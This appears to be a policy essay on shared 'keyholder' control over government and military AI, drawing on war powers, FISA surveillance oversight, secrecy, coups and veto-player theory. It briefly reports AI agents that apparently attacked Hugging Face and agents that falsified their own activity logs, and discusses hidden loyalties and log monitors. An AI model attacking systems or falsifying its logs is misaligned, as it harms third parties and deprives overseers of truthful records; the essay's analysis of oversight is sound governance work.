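OpenAI already had the authority to stop its own agents during the Hugging Face attack, but it didn't realise that they were the attackers until a week after the attack ended. Waiting an hour for a keyholder to approve a shutdown would have added almost nothing to that delay. Later attacks may be much faster, since GPT-6.2 Astra got through the British institute's simulated network in about five hours. An attack of that length would leave time to phone a judge only if somebody noticed it early.

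Waiting does harm in the slower rows too. If criminals already have a model that finds software flaws, holding back a better one for 30 days also keeps it from the people repairing those flaws. The June order's early access for trusted partners reduces that harm.

A president could also claim that a decision was an emergency when it could have waited. He might say that a terrorist threat meant the search for suspects had to start that night, and then keep it running through the next election. The law would therefore have to define an emergency in advance, and someone other than the president would have to confirm soon afterwards that there had been one.

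### Sharing a decision that can't wait

Keyholders can approve a fast action in advance, within limits. Congress could let an automated defence system disconnect infected machines on government networks but forbid it to break into computers abroad. The system could then disconnect infected machines within milliseconds, but would need approval before doing anything else.

President Eisenhower approved some uses of nuclear weapons in advance, and his successors took decades to withdraw that approval. In April 1956 he let air-defence forces use them against bombers attacking American territory. By 1959 certain commanders could order nuclear strikes after a major attack if there was no time to reach him. Standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, apparently regardless of which country was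 responsible. Lyndon Johnson revised these orders in October 1968 on the unanimous advice of his advisers. Knight-Boyle dates the end of the last formal advance authority to about 1992, by which time better communications had made such permissions less necessary. Advance approval for AI would need narrow limits and an expiry date, so that somebody has to review it.

Under one arrangement, any keyholder can stop a system alone, but all of them must agree before it restarts. This suits a training run, where a mistaken stop loses a few days of work, but not missile defences during an attack.

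An order that lapses unless another keyholder confirms it within, say, 48 hours would work for shutting down a model and for other reversible actions, such as disconnecting a network. It would not work for publishing a model's weights, because thousands of people might have copies by the time the order lapsed.

When an action is both immediate and irreversible, other bodies can only review it afterwards. Forethought wants agencies to keep logs that would show what an AI system did and who gave the orders. An official may behave better if he expects a congressional committee to read those logs next week, unless he expects to control the committee by then.

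Keyholders may eventually get faster too. Forethought suggests that lawmaking and judicial review may one day have to run at machine speed, but admits it has no great answers on how to do this democratically. A court could have its own AI system check the executive's orders within seconds, but anyone who secretly retrained that system would control the court's key.

### The War Powers Resolution's two clocks

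Under the War Powers Resolution, a president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. He must withdraw them within 60 days of the notice unless Congress has authorised the fighting, though he can take up to 30 more days to do so safely.

The 2026 war with Iran tested these deadlines. The United States attacked on 28 February and Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60-day limit expired on 1 May (CBS News, *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices*). *Trump is supposed to get Congress' approval* (Rimmer, 2026) reports that members disagreed about the deadline. Some thought Trump could simply take the extra 30 days, while Pete Hegseth told senators that a ceasefire in early April had paused or stopped the clock. On 30 April the Senate rejected a sixth attempt to halt the war, and Congress left Washington for a week.

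On 1 May Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities with Iran had "terminated". American ships were still blockading Iran's ports, as Senator Tim Kaine pointed out in Fox News' *Congress ignores key deadline as Republicans ready 'restraint' on Trump's war* (2026). Six days later the United States bombed Qeshm port and the city of Bandar Abbas. Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026) reports that an American official said the strikes did not restart the war.

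Congress eventually objected. On 23 June the Senate adopted a resolution directing Trump to end the war or seek authorisation, but it lacked the force of law (Outside the Beltway, *Congress Invokes War Powers Resolution on Iran War*, 2026). A month later four House Republicans joined the Democrats to pass a resolution directing him to end the war (CBS News, *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers*, 2026). But on 24 September, almost five months after the deadline, the Senate narrowly rejected another resolution to halt the war (Mascaro, *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war*, 2026).

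The law was supposed to require the president to win a vote to continue, but in practice his opponents had to win votes to stop him. Since the *Chadha* ruling, a binding vote to stop him needs either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

The deadline still had some influence. The day before it expired, Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, voted for the first time to halt the war, and said the 60 days were a requirement (KIOS's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026)). The administration also filed a report acknowledging that hostilities had begun on 28 February, a concession that presidents usually avoid, according to Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution*. But nobody enforced the deadline. Senator Adam Schiff told Fox News that he couldn't imagine the Supreme Court constraining Trump's war powers. Senator John Curtis suggested a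 more practical approach, refusing further money for the war until Congress authorised it.

A time limit on emergency uses of AI would have to close these gaps. It should run from a recorded event, such as the moment someone switches the system on, and a pause should not reset it. Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reported that the administration planned to restart the 60 days if fighting with Iran resumed. Under a similar rule, a president could switch off an emergency surveillance system on day 59, switch it on again on day 61, and get another 60 days. Sixty days would also be far too long for most AI emergencies.

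Above all, the system should stop without anyone having to order it. If it ran on chips whose licence expired after 48 hours, the president would need another keyholder's signature to continue, and couldn't avoid that requirement by calling the emergency "terminated". Until such chips exist, a time limit on emergency AI use would depend, like the War Powers Resolution, on officials willing to obey the law and a Congress willing to cut off the money.

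### A race measured in months

Speaker Johnson's warning that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race with China is separate from the argument from speed, which is about who can stop an attack tonight. Johnson's concern is who will have the better models next year. A two-day wait for a judge could hardly decide a race that lasts years, unless developers had to wait repeatedly.

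Shared control slows a developer more when the delays add up. Suppose a reviewer holds each finished model for 30 days while the developer trains the next one. Customers get every model a month late, but the research stays roughly on schedule. If the developer instead has to wait 30 days before starting each large training run, and each run builds on the last, it is 120 days behind after four runs. Requiring approval before training therefore puts a developer further behind in a race than requiring approval before release, unless the keyholders review each run while the developer is still preparing it.

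The harm from a delay also depends on the size of the American lead. A 30-day delay would use up about a twelfth of a one-year lead, but most of a six-week lead. OpenAI evidently thought a two-week delay was acceptable when it paused some of its training. That pause didn't lose the race, which counts against the claim that *any* delay would.

A second keyholder for domestic uses of AI, such as the search for suspects, wouldn't delay a single training run.

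## Whether secrecy permits more keyholders

Even when there is time to consult several keyholders, the government may not want to tell them what it is doing. Each keyholder has to learn something about a decision to judge it, and usually brings in advisers. A senator might boast to a reporter, or an allied minister might have a spy on his staff. If China learned which software flaw an American AI system was going to exploit, it could fix the flaw before the attack. A leak of the model's weights would be worse, because nobody could get them back.

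Another keyholder adds less risk of a leak when more people already know the secret. Suppose 1,000 employees can reach a model's weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Adding ten keyholders who are each ten times as likely to leak raises it only to about 67%. But if five equally careful officials know about a planned cyberattack, the risk is about 0.5%, and the same ten keyholders raise it to about 10%.

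The argument from secrecy is therefore strongest for plans that very few people know about, but plans to seize power are usually among them. Forethought warns that leaders could demand exclusive access to the best AI on security grounds, so a president trying to escape oversight could make the same argument as one worried about spies.

### What a keyholder needs to know

Keyholders can often make a decision without learning the part of a secret that would help an enemy. For example, an ally could hold a share of the key to encrypted weights and decide whether to use it without seeing the weights.

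| Secret | What someone could do with it | What a keyholder needs in order to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model | Test results, and a list of who may use the model for what |
| Software flaws that a model has found | Attack the software, or repair it before an American operation | How serious the flaws are, and whether the government will warn the software's maker |
| Names of suspects | Warn them, or ruin an innocent person | The rule for choosing suspects, and totals by party and region |
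| Target of a military strike | Move or defend it | The target itself |

The separation fails for a military strike, because nobody can judge whether an attack is justified without knowing what it would hit. In the other cases, the keyholder relies on a summary that the executive writes, and a department could leave out a test that went badly. Someone outside the executive therefore has to check the summary against the system.

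### The lawmakers who funded the bomb

During the Second World War, the War Department at first paid for the Manhattan Project, the programme to build the atomic bomb, with money Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 it needed new money. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) names seven lawmakers who learned the secret: three leaders of the House, two leaders of the Senate and two senior members of the Senate's military appropriations subcommittee.

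War Secretary Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush told the House leaders about the bomb project's cost, schedule and science. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled that the leaders approved "without reservation". The leaders promised to tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question certain items. Congress then approved $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production", according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson. She found no debate about that item in either chamber's record.

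These lawmakers could have refused the money, so they had more power than if they had only been notified. But they were poorly equipped to use that power. Senator Elmer Thomas wrote that he had never heard of nuclear fission before his briefing. Approving the money also gave them no say in how the United States would use the bomb.

Other members had to vote for the money without knowing what it was for. In February 1945 Patterson, the under secretary of war, described growing impatience in Congress with a project that employed 120,000 people (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). He had told a House subcommittee that the project had already cost $1.2 billion, then declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Representative Albert Engel, a Republican who hunted for waste in military spending, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson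 recommended showing Engel rough costs for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy the congressman for the time being.

Engel eventually visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Senator Harry Truman, who led his own inquiry into military waste, had earlier stopped asking about the project when Stimson told him it was secret. He learned what it was only after he became president.

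The project kept its secret from Congress better than from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project. The briefed lawmakers weren't perfectly discreet either. The House speaker, Sam Rayburn, said he once caught one of them looking guilty beside a reporter, who had apparently just heard the secret. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter didn't.

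### Notice to eight leaders

Under current American law, the president normally has to inform the House and Senate intelligence committees about covert action, meaning operations abroad that hide the government's role. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the notice to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. They can object, but they don't vote on the operation, and by custom they can't discuss it with their staff.

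An objection can still change a secret operation. In 2004 Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, reportedly protested against a secret plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election, and the administration scaled it back. But leaders can't object very effectively to an operation they don't understand.

After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush's administration gave similarly restricted briefings on a programme that intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice-President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, because he couldn't consult his staff, felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The briefing reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a programme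 Congress had restricted a few months earlier. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the interception continued. Most of Congress learned of it from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

The administration could then reply that it had told congressional leaders. Restricted notice can therefore leave a keyholder worse off than no notice, because it makes her look responsible for something she couldn't examine or stop.

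Congress improved the procedure for covert action in 2010. When the president limits a notice to the eight leaders, he must also tell the other members of the intelligence committees that the notice exists and give them a general description. Within 180 days he must either show them the full notice or explain in writing why he still can't. The members therefore know enough to ask questions, though they can't veto the action.

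### A court that usually hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has much more power than the eight leaders. Congress created it in 1978, after investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons. Its eleven federal judges meet in secret, read sworn applications and can refuse permission for surveillance.

The court's judges seldom refuse applications outright. Between 1979 and 2012 the court approved almost 34,000 and rejected 11. But those figures understate its scrutiny, because judges often demand changes first. In 2017, when the court was publishing fuller figures, it received 1,614 applications, modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 completely.

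The court's greater weakness is that it depends on the government for its facts. In 2011 a judge ruled that one of the National Security Agency's collection methods was unconstitutional, and the agency changed it. The judge also complained that the government had admitted to substantially misdescribing a major surveillance programme for the third time in less than three years.

Hearing only the government's lawyers can also lead judges to misread the law. From 2006 the court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked one of the court's orders, and civil liberties lawyers then challenged the programme in the ordinary courts. An appeals court heard both sides and ruled in 2015 that the law didn't authorise the programme.

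A month later, Congress let the surveillance court appoint outside advocates with security clearances to argue about new or important legal questions. In 2018 a judge agreed with them that the FBI needed to keep better records of its searches for Americans' messages. The FBI appealed, lost and changed its rules.

But the judges choose when to hear an advocate, and most applications don't get one. No advocate took part when the FBI applied to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. An inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. The newsletter writer Locke Step argues in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that the Page case still supports court review, because the inspector general could find the errors only by checking what officials had sworn to the court.

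### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the surveillance law requires much less of officials. Each year the court approves rules for collecting the communications of foreigners abroad, but it doesn't approve the individual targets. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. In April 2022 the court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Locke Step. They included searches for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

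The programme also matters a great deal to the government, which told NPR that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

In March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts find Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. It still approved another year of surveillance, according to WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The agencies hadn't logged these uses of the filters as searches, so auditors had no record of them to check. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that over 99% of the bureau's searches followed the rules (Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). That could be true of the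 searches the bureau counted, but the figure wouldn't include any it didn't count.

AI could make such searches even harder to count. If a system reads every message and gives officials only a list of suspicious people, nobody needs to search for an American by name.

Congress had a chance to demand changes because Section 702 was due to expire. In April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend it until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). The House then rejected a three-week extension. Democrats objected to Trump's acting director of national intelligence, and some Republicans wanted to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans.

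Section 702 of FISA expired on 12 June, but the surveillance continued. The court's approval lasts a year even if the law lapses, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the surveillance. He and other officials still wanted Congress to renew the law, partly because companies might stop cooperating. By 18 November nobody had settled whether the renewal would go into the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

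If Congress sets an expiry date for a law allowing AI surveillance, it should make any approvals under that law expire on the same day. Otherwise a government could obtain a year's approval shortly before the deadline and continue the surveillance without Congress renewing the law.

### Secret contents, public existence

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register of important decisions about frontier AI that would include military and intelligence programmes. Officials would make each entry before they acted, naming the person who decided and recording the evidence, any objections and whether anyone could still stop the action. The government could classify the contents of an entry but never its existence, and it would have to state why it was withholding something and for how long.

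If the Justice Department used an AI system to search for suspects, the public might see only that a named official had approved the system for domestic investigations on 3 March. The details might stay secret for two years, but Congress would know whom to question.

Knowing that a secret exists can be useful, as a 2019 case shows. An intelligence officer had complained that Trump was pressing Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint from Congress, but an inspector general told the House Intelligence Committee that it existed. The committee demanded the complaint and received it a little over two weeks later.

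Sometimes the most sensitive part of a secret is its existence. In 1943, Germany would have learned a great deal from a public entry about an American uranium weapon. In such cases, the register could be open to a congressional committee but closed to the public, like the notices under the 2010 rule.

A more serious problem is that an official planning a crime could leave the decision out of the register. Congress could make this harder by forbidding agencies to pay for AI computing without an entry number from the register. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could then compare the register with the invoices. Forethought wants this office to do more audits of AI in national security.

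### Logs, experts and whistleblowers

A register records approvals, but a committee also needs to know what officials do with an approved system. The logs and automatic alerts that Forethought proposes would help with that. Lawfare raises the question of whether software could audit a government AI system without revealing sensitive information. Such software might, for instance, report that officials had searched for 40 members of the opposition but withhold the names.

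Officials must not be able to decide what counts as a search, as they did with the Section 702 filters, and the AI system shouldn't write its own log. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs in July 2026 and recommend that a separate system keep the record.

Even accurate logs could overwhelm the people reading them. Suppose officials make 100,000 searches a day and ten are abusive. A monitor that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. A committee would need staff to sort through the alerts, and an official could hide an abuse among the false ones.

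Those staff would need security clearances and enough technical knowledge to understand the system. The experts in O'Keefe's proposed congressional office would have both. Rockefeller struggled mostly because he couldn't ask anybody, so allowing each briefed leader to bring even one such expert would help. But executive agencies grant the clearances, which lets a president delay or refuse them. Congress could require a decision within a fixed time and let rejected applicants appeal to a judge.

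Whistleblowers can reveal abuses that never appear in a log. In 2019 the inspector general could report the Ukraine complaint only because an intelligence officer had risked making it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Forethought wants the law to make it easier for people in national security to talk to Congress. This would give legislators information without making it public, but it would help less as AI replaced those people.

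### What secrecy costs, and how little is known about leaks

The harm from a leak has to be weighed against the harm from keeping keyholders ignorant. If the public learned that the Justice Department used AI to look for suspects, some criminals might become more careful, but if Congress didn't know, the department could investigate the president's opponents for years. Giving a few experts full access to the system and telling the public it exists therefore seem well worth the risk. One leak could ruin a planned cyberattack on a foreign army, so two or three keyholders with cleared advisers would be safer than a large committee, but secrecy alone doesn't justify having no keyholders.

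To find out how fast the risk grows, researchers would need to compare similar secret programmes with different numbers of keyholders, and to separate overseers from the people doing the work and careless remarks from deliberate spying. There seems to be no public data for this. A simple comparison of past programmes could also mislead, because governments tell the fewest people about their most valuable secrets, which spies try hardest to steal.

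The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage (Aftergood 2014, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*). Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In one investigation, agents traced sermons about the power of uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. The total is about one case for every 80 people employed in February 1945, though many more people worked on the project over its lifetime. Rayburn's story suggests one leak among seven lawmakers, but seven people are far too few to establish a rate.

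Later cases don't settle the matter either. The largest American leaks of recent decades came from people who worked for the executive branch, such as Snowden, a contractor, and not from congressional overseers. But far more people have access to secrets there, so this doesn't show that an individual overseer is less likely to leak. In 2018 the Senate Intelligence Committee's former security director pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, although prosecutors didn't charge him with leaking classified information.

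Congress could test whether keyholders leak by giving each one a slightly different version of a harmless secret and watching which versions reached the press. This would measure gossip better than espionage, since a competent spy wouldn't publish what he learned. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's own historians wrongly believed that agents had stopped any substantial leak to foreign spies (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

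## Whether several keyholders would act independently

Every extra keyholder adds some delay and some risk of a leak, so each one should also add protection. A simple model shows when that happens. Suppose the Justice Department repeatedly requests permission to search for suspects with its AI system, and each keyholder wrongly approves 10% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses 10% of the needed ones. These figures are invented to make the rules easy to compare.

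If each keyholder wrongly approves 10% of abusive requests and wrongly refuses 10% of needed ones, and three keyholders who judge separately must all approve, only 0.1% (0.1<sup>3</sup>) of abusive requests get through, because all three have to be wrong. But 27.1% (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>) of needed requests are blocked, because one refusal is enough. If two approvals out of three are enough, both error rates are 2.8%.

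This assumes that the keyholders make their mistakes independently. If they always agree, three keyholders are no better than one. The middle column shows what happens if they share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Rule (abuses approved / needed requests refused) | Separate judgements | Shared judgement half the time | Always the same judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
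| One keyholder | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% / 27.1% | 5.1% / 18.6% | 10% / 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% / 2.8% | 6.4% / 6.4% | 10% / 10% |

Keyholders' independence matters more than their number, because even occasional shared judgement makes them a much weaker check. Suppose each keyholder wrongly approves 10% of abuses and wrongly refuses 10% of needed requests. If ten keyholders must all approve, but in a fifth of cases they share one judgement, perhaps because they belong to the same party, they approve about 2% of abuses and refuse 54% of needed requests. Two fully independent keyholders who must both approve would let through only 1% of abuses and refuse 19% of needed requests.

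### Rules for starting and for stopping

How many keyholders should have to approve a request depends on how much more harm an abuse does than the wrongful refusal of a needed request. Suppose that 10 of every 100 requests are abusive, and that three keyholders each judge independently and are wrong 10% of the time. Requiring all three approvals lets through 0.01 abuses on average and blocks about 24 needed requests. Requiring two lets through 0.28 abuses and blocks 2.5 needed requests. Requiring all three is therefore better only if one abuse does more than 81 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. That may well be true of retraining an automated army to obey one man, but probably not of a search for tax fraud.

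Requiring unanimity to stop a system makes a dangerous one more likely to keep running. Suppose three keyholders each misjudge a system 10% of the time, independently of one another. If any one of them can halt it, a dangerous system keeps running only when all three miss the danger, which happens 0.1% of the time, but they halt a sound system 27.1% of the time. If all three must agree to halt it, a dangerous system keeps running 27.1% of the time. A law that required unanimity for both decisions would make a surveillance system hard to start and also hard to stop.

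### Party and appointment

James Madison expected officials in different branches to check one another because each would defend the power of his own office. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that American officials mostly defend their party instead. On this view, the branches check each other much less when one party controls them all than when different parties do.

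Presidential impeachment trials suggest that officials in different branches may not act independently when they share a party. In 1999, all 45 Democratic senators voted to acquit Bill Clinton. In 2021, 43 of the 50 Republican senators voted to acquit Donald Trump, and every Democrat voted to convict him. The charges were very different, but party predicted nearly all the votes both times.

The House and Senate are more independent of the president when the opposition controls both. But they are then also more likely to agree with each other, so requiring the consent of both adds less than it seems to. Giving a key to the largest party opposed to the president would keep at least one keyholder independent of him, whoever won the election. But that party would have a motive to refuse things the country needed, just to make him fail.

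A keyholder appointed by the president may be loyal to him or afraid of him. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, but the third official in line carried out the order. Forethought cites the episode as an example of officials refusing an unethical instruction, but it also shows that a president can get around refusals by asking other officials until one agrees.

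In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon, by eight votes to none, to hand over his secret tapes. Three of the eight justices were his own appointees, but he couldn't dismiss them. Whether the president can remove officials therefore seems to matter more than how they were appointed. Forethought suggests that the legislature should approve both appointments to and removals from the top posts in any centralised AI project. The Senate had already confirmed the attorney general in 1973, so approval of removals is the part that would have helped then.

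### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's vote to end martial law tested whether several keyholders would act independently under extreme pressure. The constitution let a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members overrule President Yoon Suk Yeol, and all 190 who reached the chamber voted to do so.

Party made a large difference to who took part in the vote to end martial law. Yoon's party had 108 seats, and 18 of its members took part. Opposition parties and independents held the other 192 seats, and 172 of those members took part. If the seat totals had been reversed and each side had taken part at the same rate, about 129 members would have voted, 22 too few to end martial law. This estimate is rough because a president with a majority would have had less reason to declare martial law, and some members couldn't get into the building.

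The vote also depended on soldiers holding back. Troops broke windows and entered the building but never stormed the chamber. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the door and drag people out, and that he hadn't done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the command that defends the capital, testified that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

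In April 2025, the Constitutional Court's eight judges, including one Yoon had nominated, voted unanimously to remove him from office. The court found that the assembly could vote so quickly because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders only half-heartedly. Forethought thinks the commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

The assembly's key was formally independent of the army, but the assembly could use it only because some officers held back. Robots that obeyed the president could have kept the members out of the chamber, leaving 190 determined opponents with nowhere to vote. A legislature with a key over an automated army therefore needs a way to vote when it can't meet, and the robots need to stop when it votes against them.

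### What rival armies do to coups

Many rulers have tried to protect themselves from their own army by creating a second force outside its command, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, a practice called counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin (2018) used 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries to test whether it works. De Bruin (2021) describes a dataset that records how governments commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010.

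De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed where rival forces exist. This is mainly because some soldiers have an incentive to resist, rather than because plotters find it harder to coordinate several forces. A presidential guard, for example, may expect the new rulers to disband it.

However, counterbalancing doesn't make coup attempts rarer, and creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year. Existing officers may resent losing money and status to a rival. But a ruler may create a new force when he already expects a coup, so it is hard to prove that the force is the cause. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that the size of the military doesn't seem to explain the book's results. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo doubts that rival forces prevent coups, and would have liked to see whether the book's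 finding about coup success holds with other measures of counterbalancing.

De Bruin's finding suggests giving AI keyholders something to lose if someone seizes power. Judges who expect a usurper to abolish their court have more reason to refuse him than a committee of experts who could keep their jobs under anyone. The finding also suggests creating the keys early. If Congress announces that an army will need a second key starting next year, a general who wants to seize power has a reason to act this year.

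But the comparison is imperfect, because AI keyholders would mainly have to protect the country from its ruler, which is not what most counterweights do when they protect a ruler from his army. For example, an automated presidential guard might defeat a coup by a general and then help the president carry out one himself.

### Deadlock

Independent keyholders disagree more often, which makes them useful but also causes deadlock. The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the standard theory in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players and when their views are further apart.

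For example, suppose a surveillance law has a scope between 0 (no searches) and 10 (any search), and the present scope is 4. Each of three keyholders prefers the scope closest to its ideal. If their ideals are 2, 6 and 9, nothing can change, because the first wants a narrower law and the others want a wider one. If their ideals are 6, 7 and 9, all three would accept any scope between 4 and 8. Removing the keyholder at 7 would make no difference, since it accepts whatever the other two both accept. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Similarly, in the model of mistakes, a keyholder that always agrees with another adds no protection.

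Deadlock protects whatever is already in place, including a default ban like O'Keefe's. Tsebelis also argued that judges and officials gain freedom when veto players can't agree on a new law to overrule them. If five bodies had to approve every change to the rules on government AI, a president could interpret an old rule loosely, and the five might never agree on a correction.

From the middle of the seventeenth century, any single deputy in Poland's parliament, the Sejm, could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments bribed deputies, and during the 30-year reign of Augustus III only one Sejm passed any laws. Although the deputies were independent of their king, some came under Russian or Prussian influence. If any one member state could block an AI project, the project's rivals would have a similar reason to bribe or threaten the weakest member.

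### Several projects instead of several keyholders

Some people doubt that any group of keyholders could control a single AI project, and would rather have several projects that check one another. Forethought gives three reasons to think that a single project raises the risk of a coup:

- It makes secret loyalties harder to find. Outsiders would know much less than the project about how to hide a loyalty or detect one, and any AI that the project used to audit itself might share the loyalty. There would also be no comparable models from other developers to watch over its systems in the army.
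- It makes exclusive access more likely, because a project without competitors has less reason to sell its best models.
- It creates a single point of failure. If the government and the army bought all their AI from one project, one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system at once.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) acknowledges that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect its weights better, but finds each advantage less certain than it looks. American companies would stop racing one another, but China might speed up in response. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, but it would also attract more serious attacks. Competition can improve safety too, since companies have reasons to examine each other's models and to look more responsible than their rivals.

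The note calls the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but its best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. A single project could have internal checks and let many companies adapt and sell its models. But its leaders could reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good models to survive. MacAskill disagrees. In his Forethought plan for an international project, he says that most of the gains come from a monopoly on AGI that also keeps the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, which is why he cares so much about how the project's members vote.

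Competing companies check a government much less well than they check one another, because a president who wants to misuse AI needs only one willing supplier. If three companies decided independently and each had a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree would be 27.1%, up from 10% with a single company. Congress would do better to apply the key to the government as buyer, so that a refusal would hold whichever company offered the system.

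The companies may not be very independent either. They buy similar chips, hire from the same small group of researchers and answer to the same government. Forethought notes that an army could buy from several manufacturers and still have a single point of failure if those manufacturers all used one developer's AI to design their weapons. The 2024 note adds that good versions of both arrangements probably depend on the American government doing its job well. A government that couldn't be trusted to run one project might also do a poor job of regulating several.

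The two approaches can be combined. For example, Forethought suggests that companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. It also suggests making the leading company sell its competitors the weights of older models, trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. The competitors would then have a model good enough to help them examine the leader's. However, a leading company trying to seize power quickly might stop selling.

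### Companies with shareholders everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading the ownership of AI companies instead of creating new public bodies. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. America's rivals could also invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government could block a dangerous product but would promise not to nationalise the companies. The companies would also put some data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

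Under this arrangement, the company and the government each hold a key over each product, since the company can decline to make it and the government can forbid it. Bostrom thinks that property law may be more reliable than rules made specially for AGI, because so many powerful people depend on it. An American senator with shares in the company, for example, would lose money if the president seized it. Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether there should be one company or several, but he points out that if one of several refuses to make a harmful product, another may make it.

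Bostrom estimates that his plan would spread ownership more equally than a project owned equally by all Americans, which would exclude about 96% of humanity. But control could still be concentrated, because in his example some shares carry one vote, some 10 and some 1,000. If founders owned 1% of the company in shares with 1,000 votes and everyone else had ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only an illustration and that votes should ideally be widely spread too.

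The bigger weakness is that shareholders mostly want the same thing. When a government threatens to ruin a company unless it drops a restriction, investors in Tokyo and Toronto may both want it to give in, and a million shareholders would then act like one keyholder. The proposal would probably work better against nationalisation, which threatens every investor's money, than against government surveillance that is profitable for the company. Bostrom doesn't hold the proposal with very high conviction and offers it partly so that people can compare it with others.

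### Keyholders who rely on the same information

Keyholders who belong to different parties and have secure jobs can still make the same mistake if they all read the same summary. Each may also be less careful because there are others. If a judge, a senator and an inspector must all approve a search, each may assume that the others have checked it.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems that governments use for surveillance, policing or war, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found that centralised systems under security or military institutions often escape formal oversight, but that systems with many participants can escape it too, because nobody is clearly responsible. It also found that human review is of little use when users don't follow its rules. The study relied on public sources because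 much of the detail about these systems is secret. Its findings support giving each keyholder a different question to answer. The inspector could check the test results while the judge checked the law, and each would sign only for that part.

Keyholders will probably also need AI of their own. A committee's staff can't read a million log entries, and a model advising the president on strategy could help him find gaps in the law faster than a judge could close them. Forethought wants several government bodies to have frontier AI so that no branch becomes too powerful. It also recommends training lawmakers and judges to use AI, building tools for them, and bringing in technical experts on fellowships.

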